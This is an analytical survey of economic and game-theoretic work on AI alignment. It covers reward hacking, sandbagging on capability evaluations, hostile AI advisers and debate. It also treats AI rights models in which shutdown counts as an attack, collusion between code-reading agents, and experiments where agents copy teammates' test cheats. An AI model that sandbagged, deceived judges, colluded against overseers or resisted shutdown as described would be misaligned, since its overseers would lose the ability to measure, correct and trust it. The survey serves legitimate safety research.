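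Incomplete contracts between people usually work anyway. A builder who has agreed to finish a kitchen by Friday won't knock out a supporting wall to save time, even if the contract never mentions the wall. Law, custom and the builder's reputation cover what the contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can use the same sources to fill in incomplete instructions, as people do.

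A superintelligent agent would probably know what custom requires. But a human builder also expects to lose money or customers by ignoring custom. An agent that expects no such loss would need some other reason to care about it.

### Effort goes where the score is

Gaps also distort behaviour in predictable ways. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that agents with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this result to AI. In their model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its work. Quality i matters to the designer with weight wᵢ, and the agent acts as if its weights were

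- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the score covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that it doesn't cover

Here rᵢ is the weight the score gives to quality i, and λ is how much the score, rather than the designer's real aim, drives the agent.

Suppose a coding agent divides its effort between features, which the tests check, and security, which they don't. Both matter equally to the designer, with w = r = 1, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split is therefore best for the designer. With λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on features, and the total value of its work is about 5% lower than with an even split. With λ = 0.9, it spends 99% on features, and the value is about 23% lower than with an even split.

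Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as agents use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every tool and every pair adds one quality, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100 tools.

They call reward hacking a structural equilibrium and not a correctable bug, which is too strong. Their axioms require only that the score have fewer dimensions than the work, but their proof also assumes that some qualities don't affect the score at all. A single number would cause no distortion if it rose with every quality in the right proportions. A test of the finished product can come closer to this than a check on each part. The result is still a good guide to what happens when a score leaves something out.

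### Types and reports

Bergemann and colleagues drop Wang and Huang's assumption that the designer knows what the agent can do. In their model, an agent's type consists of the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs about the state of the world, and the further information it will receive before acting. Only the agent knows its type. The designer commits to a mechanism, the agent makes a report, and the mechanism recommends a plan and sets a reward for each action. The agent then learns more about the world and acts. Prohibited actions are modeled as having an infinitely negative reward.

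A report can be a statement, but it can also be a test score, an interview answer, a track record or behaviour during training, as long as the designer's later treatment of the agent depends on it.

The model differs from ordinary mechanism design mainly in assuming that agents can hide their abilities, by failing on purpose at problems they could solve, but can't fake abilities they lack. This is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't quite hold for current evaluations. A coding agent can score above its real ability to fix bugs by special-casing its tests, so the assumption depends on tests that are hard to cheat on.

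Under a version of the revelation principle, the designer needs to consider only mechanisms in which agents report honestly and follow the recommendation. Suppose that under some complicated rules, a strong agent does best by posing as a weak one and then taking action X. The designer can instead ask for the agent's type and recommend X to any agent that admits to being strong, with the same rewards as before. The strong agent then has no reason to pose as weak. The designer may still have to give an honest agent whatever it would have gained by lying.

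The designer also has to deter agents from lying and then disobeying. An agent might deliberately fail a test of hacking ability, receive wide permissions as a result, and then use them to hack.

No such mechanism can produce every behaviour a designer might want. Suppose an agent can tell whether a piece of code is safe or flawed. The designer can't, so the reward can't depend on which it is, but the designer wants the agent to release safe code and hold back flawed code. An agent that likes releasing code might gain 5 from releasing safe code and 3 from releasing flawed code. Any bonus between 3 and 5 for holding code back makes it do what the designer wants. A saboteur might instead gain 3 from releasing flawed code and 3 from holding back safe code. No rewards can make the saboteur do what the designer wants, because the reward for holding back would have to exceed the reward for releasing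 by at least 3 when the code is flawed, and fall short of it by at least 3 when the code is safe.

Bergemann and colleagues generalize this example. If the agent would gain in total from swapping a policy's prescribed actions around a cycle of situations, rewards that depend only on its report and action can't make it follow the policy, because they cancel out over the cycle. Such rewards can restrain an agent that wants too much of something, but they can't make an agent use its knowledge for the opposite of what it wants.

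### The best limit on a biased agent

Bergemann and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the agent prefers a larger action than the human does. The best action for the human is a number θ, such as the share of a budget that a repair needs, and it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent sees θ and the human doesn't. If the agent takes action a, the human loses (a − θ)² and the agent loses (a − θ − b)², so the agent prefers to overshoot θ by its bias b. Let b be 0.25.

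| Rule | What the agent does | Average cost to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Full freedom | θ + 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Cap of 0.75 | θ + 0.25, but never more than 0.75 | about 0.042 |
| Fixed action | 0.5 | about 0.083 |

Under the cap, the agent still overspends by 0.25 whenever θ is below 0.5, which adds 0.5 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.031 to the average loss. When θ is higher, the agent spends exactly 0.75, which is sometimes too much and sometimes too little, and this adds about 0.010.

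The best cap is 1 − b for any bias up to 0.5. This equals the average value of θ in the cases where the cap binds. With a bias of 0.25, for example, the cap is 0.75 and binds when θ is between 0.5 and 1. At a bias of 0.5, the best cap is 0.5 and always binds, so the human gains nothing from the agent's knowledge. Caps aren't always the best set of permissions, but they came close in simulations.

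If the agent cares about fines, the human can do better still. A fine of 2b per unit, or 0.5 here, exactly cancels the bias:

−(a − θ − b)² − 2ba = −(a − θ)² + terms that don't depend on a

The agent then chooses θ, and the human loses nothing. But the human has to know the agent's bias and how much it minds the fine. A cap works whether or not the agent minds anything, as long as the agent can't get around it.

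If the human doesn't know the bias, and every agent can take every action, asking about it is useless. Every agent would claim whatever bias earned it the loosest cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, as long as no possible bias is too large, one cap for everybody is at least as good as any menu of permissions, and that the best one is

1 − √(average of b²) = 1 − √(mean² + variance)

Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.45. The best cap is then about 0.64, and the average loss is about 0.0648. This is slightly less than the 0.0653 for an agent whose bias is known to be 0.35, because the cap restrains the more biased agent while the less biased one remains useful.

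The paper uses "interpretability" to mean a low variance, so in this example more interpretability makes the human worse off. The label is misleading here, because a tool that revealed which of the two biases a particular agent had would let the human choose a separate cap for each, and the average cost would fall to about 0.0613. Replacing a mixed population of agents with a uniform one that has the same average bias can hurt the human in this model, but learning a particular agent's bias doesn't. The paper also shows that alignment and interpretability reinforce each other, because a better-aligned agent gets more freedom, which makes an accurate estimate of its bias more important.

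### When a low score pays

AI companies already set permissions according to test results. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI call for stronger safeguards before the companies deploy models with more dangerous abilities. A model that prefers fewer restrictions therefore has a reason to sandbag, or deliberately fail tests it could pass.

Bergemann and colleagues cite several experiments relevant to whether models can hide their abilities. Van der Weij and colleagues (2025) showed that models can underperform on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores on general benchmarks. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that models strategically underperformed when told that a high score would trigger restrictions or make them unlearn the ability. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real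 use well above chance. A model might also come to hide its abilities without planning to, if training removes only the misbehaviour that developers detect.

In the model of sandbagging, each agent has an ability c, the highest action it can take, and its bias depends on that ability. The designer chooses a cap for each score. An agent can get any score up to c, so it will always pick whichever of these has the loosest cap. Scoring honestly is therefore in every agent's interest only if the cap never falls as the score rises.

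What the designer can achieve depends on how ability and bias go together. In these examples, the weak and the strong agent are equally common:

| | Weak agent | Strong agent | Ideal caps | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias falls with ability | ability 0.7, bias 0.4 | ability 1, bias 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.9 | Each agent gets its ideal cap |
| Bias rises with ability | ability 0.8, bias 0.1 | ability 1, bias 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.6 | The strong agent would pose as weak |

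In the upper row, sandbagging would only get the strong agent a tighter cap, and the weak agent can't pass the harder test, so the designer does as well as if it knew both agents' abilities and biases. In the lower row, the designer can't give the strong agent a tighter cap than the weak agent. Its best remaining choice is a common cap of about 0.71, which it could have set without testing either agent.

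Bergemann and colleagues prove that this holds in general for their model. Evaluation gives the designer the full-information payoff if more capable agents are less biased, but it is no better than a common cap alone if they are more biased. If agents of intermediate ability are the most biased, the designer gives a range of them the same cap and loosens it only for agents that prove to be very capable.

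The result casts doubt on current safety policies because they apply stricter rules to AI models with higher scores, which the paper's theoretical model rules out. The more a company fears capable models, the less it has to gain from tests that models can fail on purpose. It could make ability harder to hide. The paper mentions one technique, adding a small amount of noise to a model's internals, which may expose some kinds of sandbagging. A company could also apply the strict rules to every model unless other evidence, such as the computing power used in training, shows that the model is weak.

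### If the AI may be an enemy

A biased agent still wants its action to follow the state of the world, so its knowledge is useful. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a harsher case, where an AI's goals are either identical to the designer's or exactly opposed to them. The designer must decide which patients to treat and can choose what information about them to give the AI.

In one example, 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. Without further information, the designer treats nobody. An attribute splits the population into groups of 40% and 60%, and the AI reports how the attribute relates to need. Suppose everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody else does. A friendly AI reports this, and the designer gets 0.4. A hostile one reports that two-thirds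 of the larger group need treatment and that nobody in the smaller group does. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the known total, so the designer can't detect the lie. The designer treats the whole larger group and gets −0.6. If the attribute is this informative, the designer gains by trusting the AI only if the probability that it is friendly is above 60%.

The designer can limit the damage by giving the AI an attribute that picks out a small group, though this also limits the possible benefit. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1% of all patients from the other 99%, the AI can cause at most 1% of patients to be treated by mistake. It can't make a case for treating the other 99%, because at most 25 in every 99 of them could need it.

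This approach works less well if about half the population needs treatment, because the AI can then make a plausible case for treating either the 1% or the 99%. Even so, as designers become more worried about hostility, such balanced groups should be the last for which they stop trusting the AI's advice. Without the AI, designers' decisions about these groups are little better than guesses, so good advice helps more.

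Both papers recommend restricting the agent's influence, but Bergemann and colleagues restrict its actions, while Fudenberg and Liang restrict what its advice can change. The second limit is valuable for control because it holds however clever the AI is. The designer makes the decision, and only the chosen attribute can alter it. Relying on it means assuming that the AI has no other way to act or persuade, and that no single mistake is catastrophic. If one wrong treatment could start an epidemic, limiting the AI's influence to 1% of patients would give little protection.

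*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes that delegating every decision to an agent requires nearly perfect alignment. Delegating particular kinds of decision can be rational even if the agent is moderately misaligned, provided it is sufficiently more knowledgeable or capable than the person.

### What the mechanisms take for granted

All these mechanisms depend on the designer keeping to the announced rules. In the lower row of the sandbagging table, both agents get a cap of 0.71 whatever they score, so the strong one loses nothing by being honest. But once it has revealed its strength, the designer would prefer to tighten its cap to 0.6. If the agent expects this, it will sandbag. Courts and reputations make promises between people credible, but an AI system can't sue its developer, and the developer can retrain it or control what it remembers of the promise.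 Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their model is static and that a designer might revise the mechanism after seeing what the agent does.

The agent must also value what the mechanism offers. Training rewards change a network whether or not it values them, but after training, an agent responds to an offer only if it cares about the computing time, permissions or approval on offer. A mechanism can hardly motivate an agent if nobody knows what the agent values. Zhou and Ackerman tried appealing to models' preferences, but this didn't reliably work.

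The principal may also not know everything the agent can do. In 2015, the economist Gabriel Carroll showed that the safest contract in this case pays the agent a fixed share of the output, so the agent earns more only when the principal does too. AISI points out that this result assumes the agent has no action that would severely harm the principal, such as corporate sabotage. The contract can take away a saboteur's pay, but that won't prevent sabotage that is worth more to the agent than its pay.

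The most important assumption is that somebody enforces the rules. The worker in the first example gained 1 by shirking and faced a 25% chance of detection, so the firm had to put a wage of 4 at risk. In general, an agent that can gain G by misbehaving, and is caught with probability d, is deterred only if it stands to lose at least G/d. A superintelligent agent that could gain 1,000 with a 1% chance of being caught would need to have at least 100,000 at risk. If it could seize the reward or disable the people who impose the penalty, no finite amount would deter it.

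Economists and AI researchers have argued about how much this matters. Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems seek influence until people lose control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear doesn't fit the large literature on agency failures. *And the AI would have got away with it too if* answers that the literature is reassuring only where institutions or rivals can detect and punish abuse. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson found that its models give little support to either side. The models rarely consider agents more intelligent than their principals, and agency rents are too narrow a measure of what could go wrong. This seems right, since a theory about how much extra a firm must pay its staff is of little use for judging the risk from staff who could take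 over the firm.

### A conflict without a referee

If nobody can enforce the rules on an agent, the agent and people are in something like the position of rival states. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model this as a game. They have in mind misaligned AI systems of moderate power, which stand some chance of escaping human control but can't be sure of winning a conflict. Each side can attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals:

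| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore | humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If both attack, each gets 1,000, but if neither had attacked, each would have got 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, and it depends on several assumptions, including that attacking is better than being attacked and that a war destroys more than a one-sided attack.

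An attack by humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Companies have good reason to do this to a misaligned system, since they want all of its work to serve them. The law treats the AI as their property and would help them. The AI therefore already expects the worst that people can do to it, so threatening it with punishment would do little to deter it.

Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Suppose these protections raise an AI's payoff for obeying people who exploit it from 0 to 1,500, and lower the people's payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to fighting, which would earn it 1,000. But the protections would fail if people earned only 3,999 from exploiting an obedient AI to begin with. The AI would need at least 1,000 to obey, and people would need at least 3,000 to prefer exploiting it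 to leaving it alone, for a total of 4,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because every improvement in its treatment lowers people's payoff and they could later change their minds.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small trades, such as a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each side earns 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, more than it could get by attacking. Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade reduces conflict among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more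 likely to vote for peace.

### Would trade keep the peace?

The count of 1,667 trades leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more trades, but no number is enough for a sufficiently impatient agent. With a discount factor γ per trade, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. At γ = 0.999, it is worth only 3,000. A small risk per trade that people will shut the AI down or replace it with a newer model has the same effect. The number of trades must also be open-ended, as Salib and Goldstein note. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, they would attack at that point, and expecting this would undermine the earlier trades too.

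Even patient players might not keep the peace, because mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Suppose lasting trade is worth V, and the AI thinks people will attack with probability p. Trading is then worth (1 − p)V to the AI, and attacking is worth 1,000p + 5,000(1 − p). At V = 5,001, the AI prefers to trade only if p is below about 0.1%. At V = 6,000 the limit is 50%, and at V = 10,000 it is 83%. Salib and Goldstein think law could help, because granting the AI rights would signal that people intend to cooperate. That signal has to be quite convincing unless trade is worth much more than conquest.

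Trade also requires that people have something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage to argue that they could. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of legal work, so it is cheaper to pay an accountant $300. In the same way, an AI that is better than people at everything might still hire them for tasks that would take it away from more valuable ones. This argument shows that trading with people can be better for the AI than leaving them alone, but not that it is better than taking their land and energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that trade could fail if the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy, or if people can't do any task that would save it valuable time.

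An agent's strength also affects the terms of peace. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so any division that gives both more than that is better than war. If a superintelligent agent would instead win 99% of the time and the war would destroy only 1%, the agent would expect 98% from fighting and people would expect about 1%. Peace is still possible in principle, but people would have to accept 2% or less. Salib and Goldstein agree that an AI with nothing to fear and nothing to gain from people would have no reason to cooperate, though they think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful.

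Contract and property rights could help an agent reach that point, because it could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law recognize an AI's contracts and property only as long as it doesn't use its wealth to become more dangerous. Enforcing that condition would require detecting and punishing violations, which is hardest with the most dangerous agents.

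The proposed remedy also reduces people's control over the AI. The model counts shutdown and retraining as attacks, so people keep the peace by not using them against an AI whose goals they dislike. This may be a good bargain if people couldn't reliably stop the AI anyway, but if they still can, they would be giving up the power to correct it in exchange for its interest in trading with them.

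## Several agents: competition, debate and collusion

A mechanism needs someone to detect violations and enforce the rules, and people may be unable to do that with a superintelligent agent. Other AI agents might be able to, because an agent of similar ability could notice a flaw that people would miss, and its designers could reward it for reporting the flaw. But the same ability may also let agents hide one another's flaws.

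### Scoring one agent by another's report

Suppose a company asks two agents whether some code is safe to release and can't check the answer itself. Bergemann and colleagues give an abstract example that fits this case. Half of all code is safe, and both agents see a pass. The other half is flawed, and exactly one agent sees the flaw, with each agent equally likely to be the one who does. The company wants both agents to approve the code if both saw a pass and to reject it otherwise, but each agent likes approving code.

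What an agent saw is evidence of what the other one saw. An agent that saw a pass should think there is a 2/3 chance that the other did too, while an agent that saw a flaw can be certain that the other saw a pass. The company can therefore score each report by how well the beliefs that go with it predict the other agent's report. The score is twice the probability given to what the other agent actually reported, minus the sum of the squared probabilities:

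| Agent's report | Other agent reports a pass | Other agent reports a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Flaw | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that saw a pass expects 5/9 from reporting it and 1/3 from inventing a flaw, while an agent that saw a flaw expects 1 from reporting it and 7/9 from hiding it. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium. The company also gives the agents a reward that cancels their preference for approval, and forbids any action that doesn't fit the reports.

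Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer can use such scores to implement any rule the agents are able to follow, as long as different types of agent have different beliefs about the others. The designer must know those beliefs and be able to make rewards as large as necessary. They cite some evidence that the idea works in practice from Qiu and colleagues (2026), who trained language models with a related score and recovered most of the accuracy the models had lost when fine-tuned to deceive.

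Both agents could score higher by making a deal. Honest agents average 2/3 each. If both always reported a pass, each would score 7/9 every time, and the company would release all the flawed code. This deal is not an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner always reports a pass can score 1 by reporting a flaw. The scheme is safe from the deal only if the agents can't enforce it.

### Making agents compete

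Bergemann and colleagues also consider two agents that each choose an action. The human wants both actions to equal a number θ that only the agents can see. Suppose one agent prefers to overshoot θ by 0.2 and the other to undershoot it by 0.2. Left alone, they do so, and the squared errors add up to 0.08.

Adding a penalty for each agent of 4.5 times the squared difference between the two actions gives them a reason to stay close together. Each still pulls towards its own preference, but they pull in opposite directions and end up only 0.02 either side of θ. The squared errors add up to 0.0008, and a heavier penalty would bring the agents closer still. This is the only equilibrium, so the agents can't settle into a worse one.

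The general result uses a more complicated reward to cover biases that aren't exact opposites. The agents' biases must still point in opposite directions, and the designer must know how the size of one depends on the size of the other. If both agents wanted to overshoot by 0.2, they would agree on θ + 0.2 and incur no fine. Two copies of one model would probably share a bias in this way. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to couple rewards when the designer knows of no link between the sizes of the biases.

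A designer could instead appoint a weaker agent to monitor a stronger one. In their model of this arrangement, the monitor can't see θ but knows the strong agent's bias, perhaps from reading its reasoning. Suppose the monitor has a bias of 0.1 toward overshooting, and the strong agent has a bias of 0.3 with probability p and no bias otherwise. If the monitor can only approve the agent's work or replace it with a fixed action, it always approves, and the human loses 0.09p on average. If the monitor can set the agent's rewards, it makes the agent overshoot by 0.1, and the human always loses 0.01. If these are the only two options, the designer should let the monitor set the rewards when p is above 1/9.

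A designer can even get perfect behaviour from a biased monitor by limiting the rewards it can choose from. Under the permitted rewards, a monitor that misstates the agent's bias will sometimes cause the agent to take an extreme action, which the monitor dislikes more than it likes getting its way. In equilibrium, the monitor therefore tells the truth and the extreme action never happens. But a monitor that honestly misjudged the bias by 0.05 would trigger the extreme action 5% of the time, so this is a dangerous way to supervise a powerful agent.

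### Debate

In a debate, two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which agent won. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains the other loses. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training agents this way when their work is too hard for people to judge directly.

Suppose Alice claims there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and the judge has time to check only one number. Alice also has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then divides that half in two, and so on. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Alice can't win with a false total against an opponent who always finds the false half, so her best strategy is to give the right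 total.

Irving and colleagues generalized this to a theorem that for every problem in the class PSPACE, some judge with limited computing time can get the right answer from a debate of moderate length if the debaters play optimally. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. By contrast, a judge who checks a single agent's work can handle only problems whose answers have short proofs.

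The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly and want only to win, and a judge who never gets the last step wrong. For human judges, Irving and colleagues rely on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, they hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium. In a small test, debaters chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to an image classifier acting as the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

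### Flaws that nobody can find

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. For example, fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that a number that fails such a test is prime. She splits the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if the number is too large to factor, he can only guess which, so he will usually challenge a true claim and lose.

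Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has come up in experiments with people as well as in theory. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids it with rules that help the side arguing for the right answer do better even with limited computing time. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people could check, which removes much of the advantage of short debates.

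*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has Bob estimate how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, instead of finding the flaw. Alice then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she splits that claim into ten more in the same way, his error at the next level is about 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of his errors, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

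Their theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of levels at which Alice splits her claims, and let ρ measure how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them:

- If Alice is honest, can answer every question in her own argument, and uses an argument with sensitivity ρ, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any opponent, however powerful.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some estimator with not much more computing power than hers can hold her average payoff to P(Alice is right)/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error.

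If Alice always gave wrong answers, she would therefore earn roughly nothing. So in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits to her best strategy knowing that Bob will then make his best reply, she answers correctly almost every time, as long as the conditions on her arguments hold for nearly all questions.

An argument has sensitivity ρ if giving each claim a chance ε of being wrong makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be right has ρ = 10. If the only good argument for a true claim is very sensitive, Alice will lose when she uses it, so the method rejects some truths to avoid accepting falsehoods. An earlier version of the theorem contained an error, which three of the researchers corrected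 by redefining this condition.

The guarantee can also be very small. With five levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/4,096 when ρ = 4, and only one part in a million when ρ = 10. The computing power Bob needs grows with the inverse square of the error he is allowed, so training agents on such small differences could take a lot of it.

### What happens when debate trains a model

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge did not change during training. In the ordinary set-up, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the debate set-up, the same model played both Alice, who wrote the solution,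 and Bob, who criticised it before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly.

| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who has read a critique | 74.7% |
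| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers, and it kept accuracy near its peak. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. On tasks with no answer key, developers couldn't tell when to stop training, so this stability matters more than two extra points of accuracy.

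Bob, the critic, didn't become the honest opponent that theory describes. Without a word limit, he won nearly every debate by writing long critiques, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers therefore limited him to between 50 and 150 words, and they think that without some such restriction, the critic will hack the judge by default. In some runs, they told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but his reward for winning overrode the instruction. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

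In a separate test, the model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained on the correct verdicts, but it was slower to learn how to convince the judge of those verdicts. A critic may therefore recognize the right answer and still fail to convince the judge. All these results are for mathematics, where an argument can be definitely right or wrong. Persuasive but wrong arguments might win more often on questions of value, and the gap in ability between a judge and a superintelligent debater would be much wider.

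### Programs that read each other's code

These designs assume that each agent tries to raise its own score. Two debaters' scores always add up to 1, so they can't both gain by colluding unless they want something other than a high score. In most other settings, agents can all gain by colluding.

Suppose an operator asks two agents to report each other's cheating. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 3. If both report, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent, so the operator can expect both to report.

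The result changes if the agents are programs that can read each other's code before they act. A program called CliqueBot stays silent if the other program's code is identical to its own and reports otherwise. If both agents run CliqueBot, both stay silent, and neither could do better by running something else. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code is enough to make both report.

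Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a sturdier program called FairBot. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. One might expect two FairBots to wait for each other forever, or to give up and defect. In fact they always cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. The argument runs as follows:

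1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there is a proof of S, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so each will cooperate, and S will be true.
3. Step 2 uses only facts about the two programs, so ordinary arithmetic can prove it. Arithmetic therefore proves "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic also proves S.
5. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

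The third step works in arithmetic here because a FairBot makes S true by acting on a proof of S. The step fails for most statements, because arithmetic can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

No program can exploit FairBot, since it cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will too (assuming that arithmetic proves no falsehoods). Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, though it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues corrected this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects.

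FairBot searches through proofs of any length, which no real machine can do. Andrew Critch showed that a version with a limit on proof length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough, but Levine lists the minimum limit as an open problem. Levine also describes a simpler approach, in which a program simulates its opponent and responds to the result. With a small probability it acts without simulating, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations is about 19 deep on average.

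Today's AI agents are very large neural networks, and it is very hard to prove anything about what they will do. These results therefore show that collusion can be stable without outside enforcement, but not that current agents could achieve it this way. With enough mutual transparency, the deal in the peer-scoring example would become an equilibrium. Each agent could run a program that always reports a pass if it can verify that the other does too, and otherwise reports a flaw. Breaking the deal would then earn an agent at most 1/9 instead of 7/9. Levine warns that transparent agents might collude against their principals in ways that people can't detect.

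### Exact copies

Copies of one model may not need to read anything to collude. Barasz and colleagues quote an argument from J. V. Howard in which each player reasons that the other is just like itself and faces the same choice, so both will decide the same way. Each gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both report, so each stays silent. Classical game theorists reject this argument, but the self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues would accept it.

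The copies don't have to be perfect for cooperation to be worthwhile. In the earlier calculation for those agents, which used the same payoffs, cooperating became worthwhile once the chance of facing a copy passed 1/3, which is equivalent to a 2/3 chance that both agents make the same choice. Copies with different instructions, different information or some randomness in their answers could match less often than that.

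Training can also set copies of a model against each other. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, Alice and Bob shared all their parameters, but Bob still attacked Alice's correct solutions because it was rewarded for winning. So using one model for both roles doesn't make collusion inevitable, at least when the roles are clear and the model has been trained extensively to compete.

### How cheating spreads

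Agents can also fail to check one another without any agreement. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each had a faulty test. No correct program could pass that test, and the instructions forbade special-casing it and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Some agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier work. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6-luna:

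| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer had rejected all but one of 172 cheats, so catching a cheat didn't stop others from copying it. In other experiments, most agents copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected. Cheating could also start without an example, since 33% of agents in teams cheated in the opening round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

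Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. If honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. Warnings were much less effective if the system had already accepted the cheat. In small teams, 82% of agents cheated after such a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

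The habit carried over to new problems in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the old agent's notes. Results also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so relying on one ranking of the models would be unwise.

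### The Hugging Face incident

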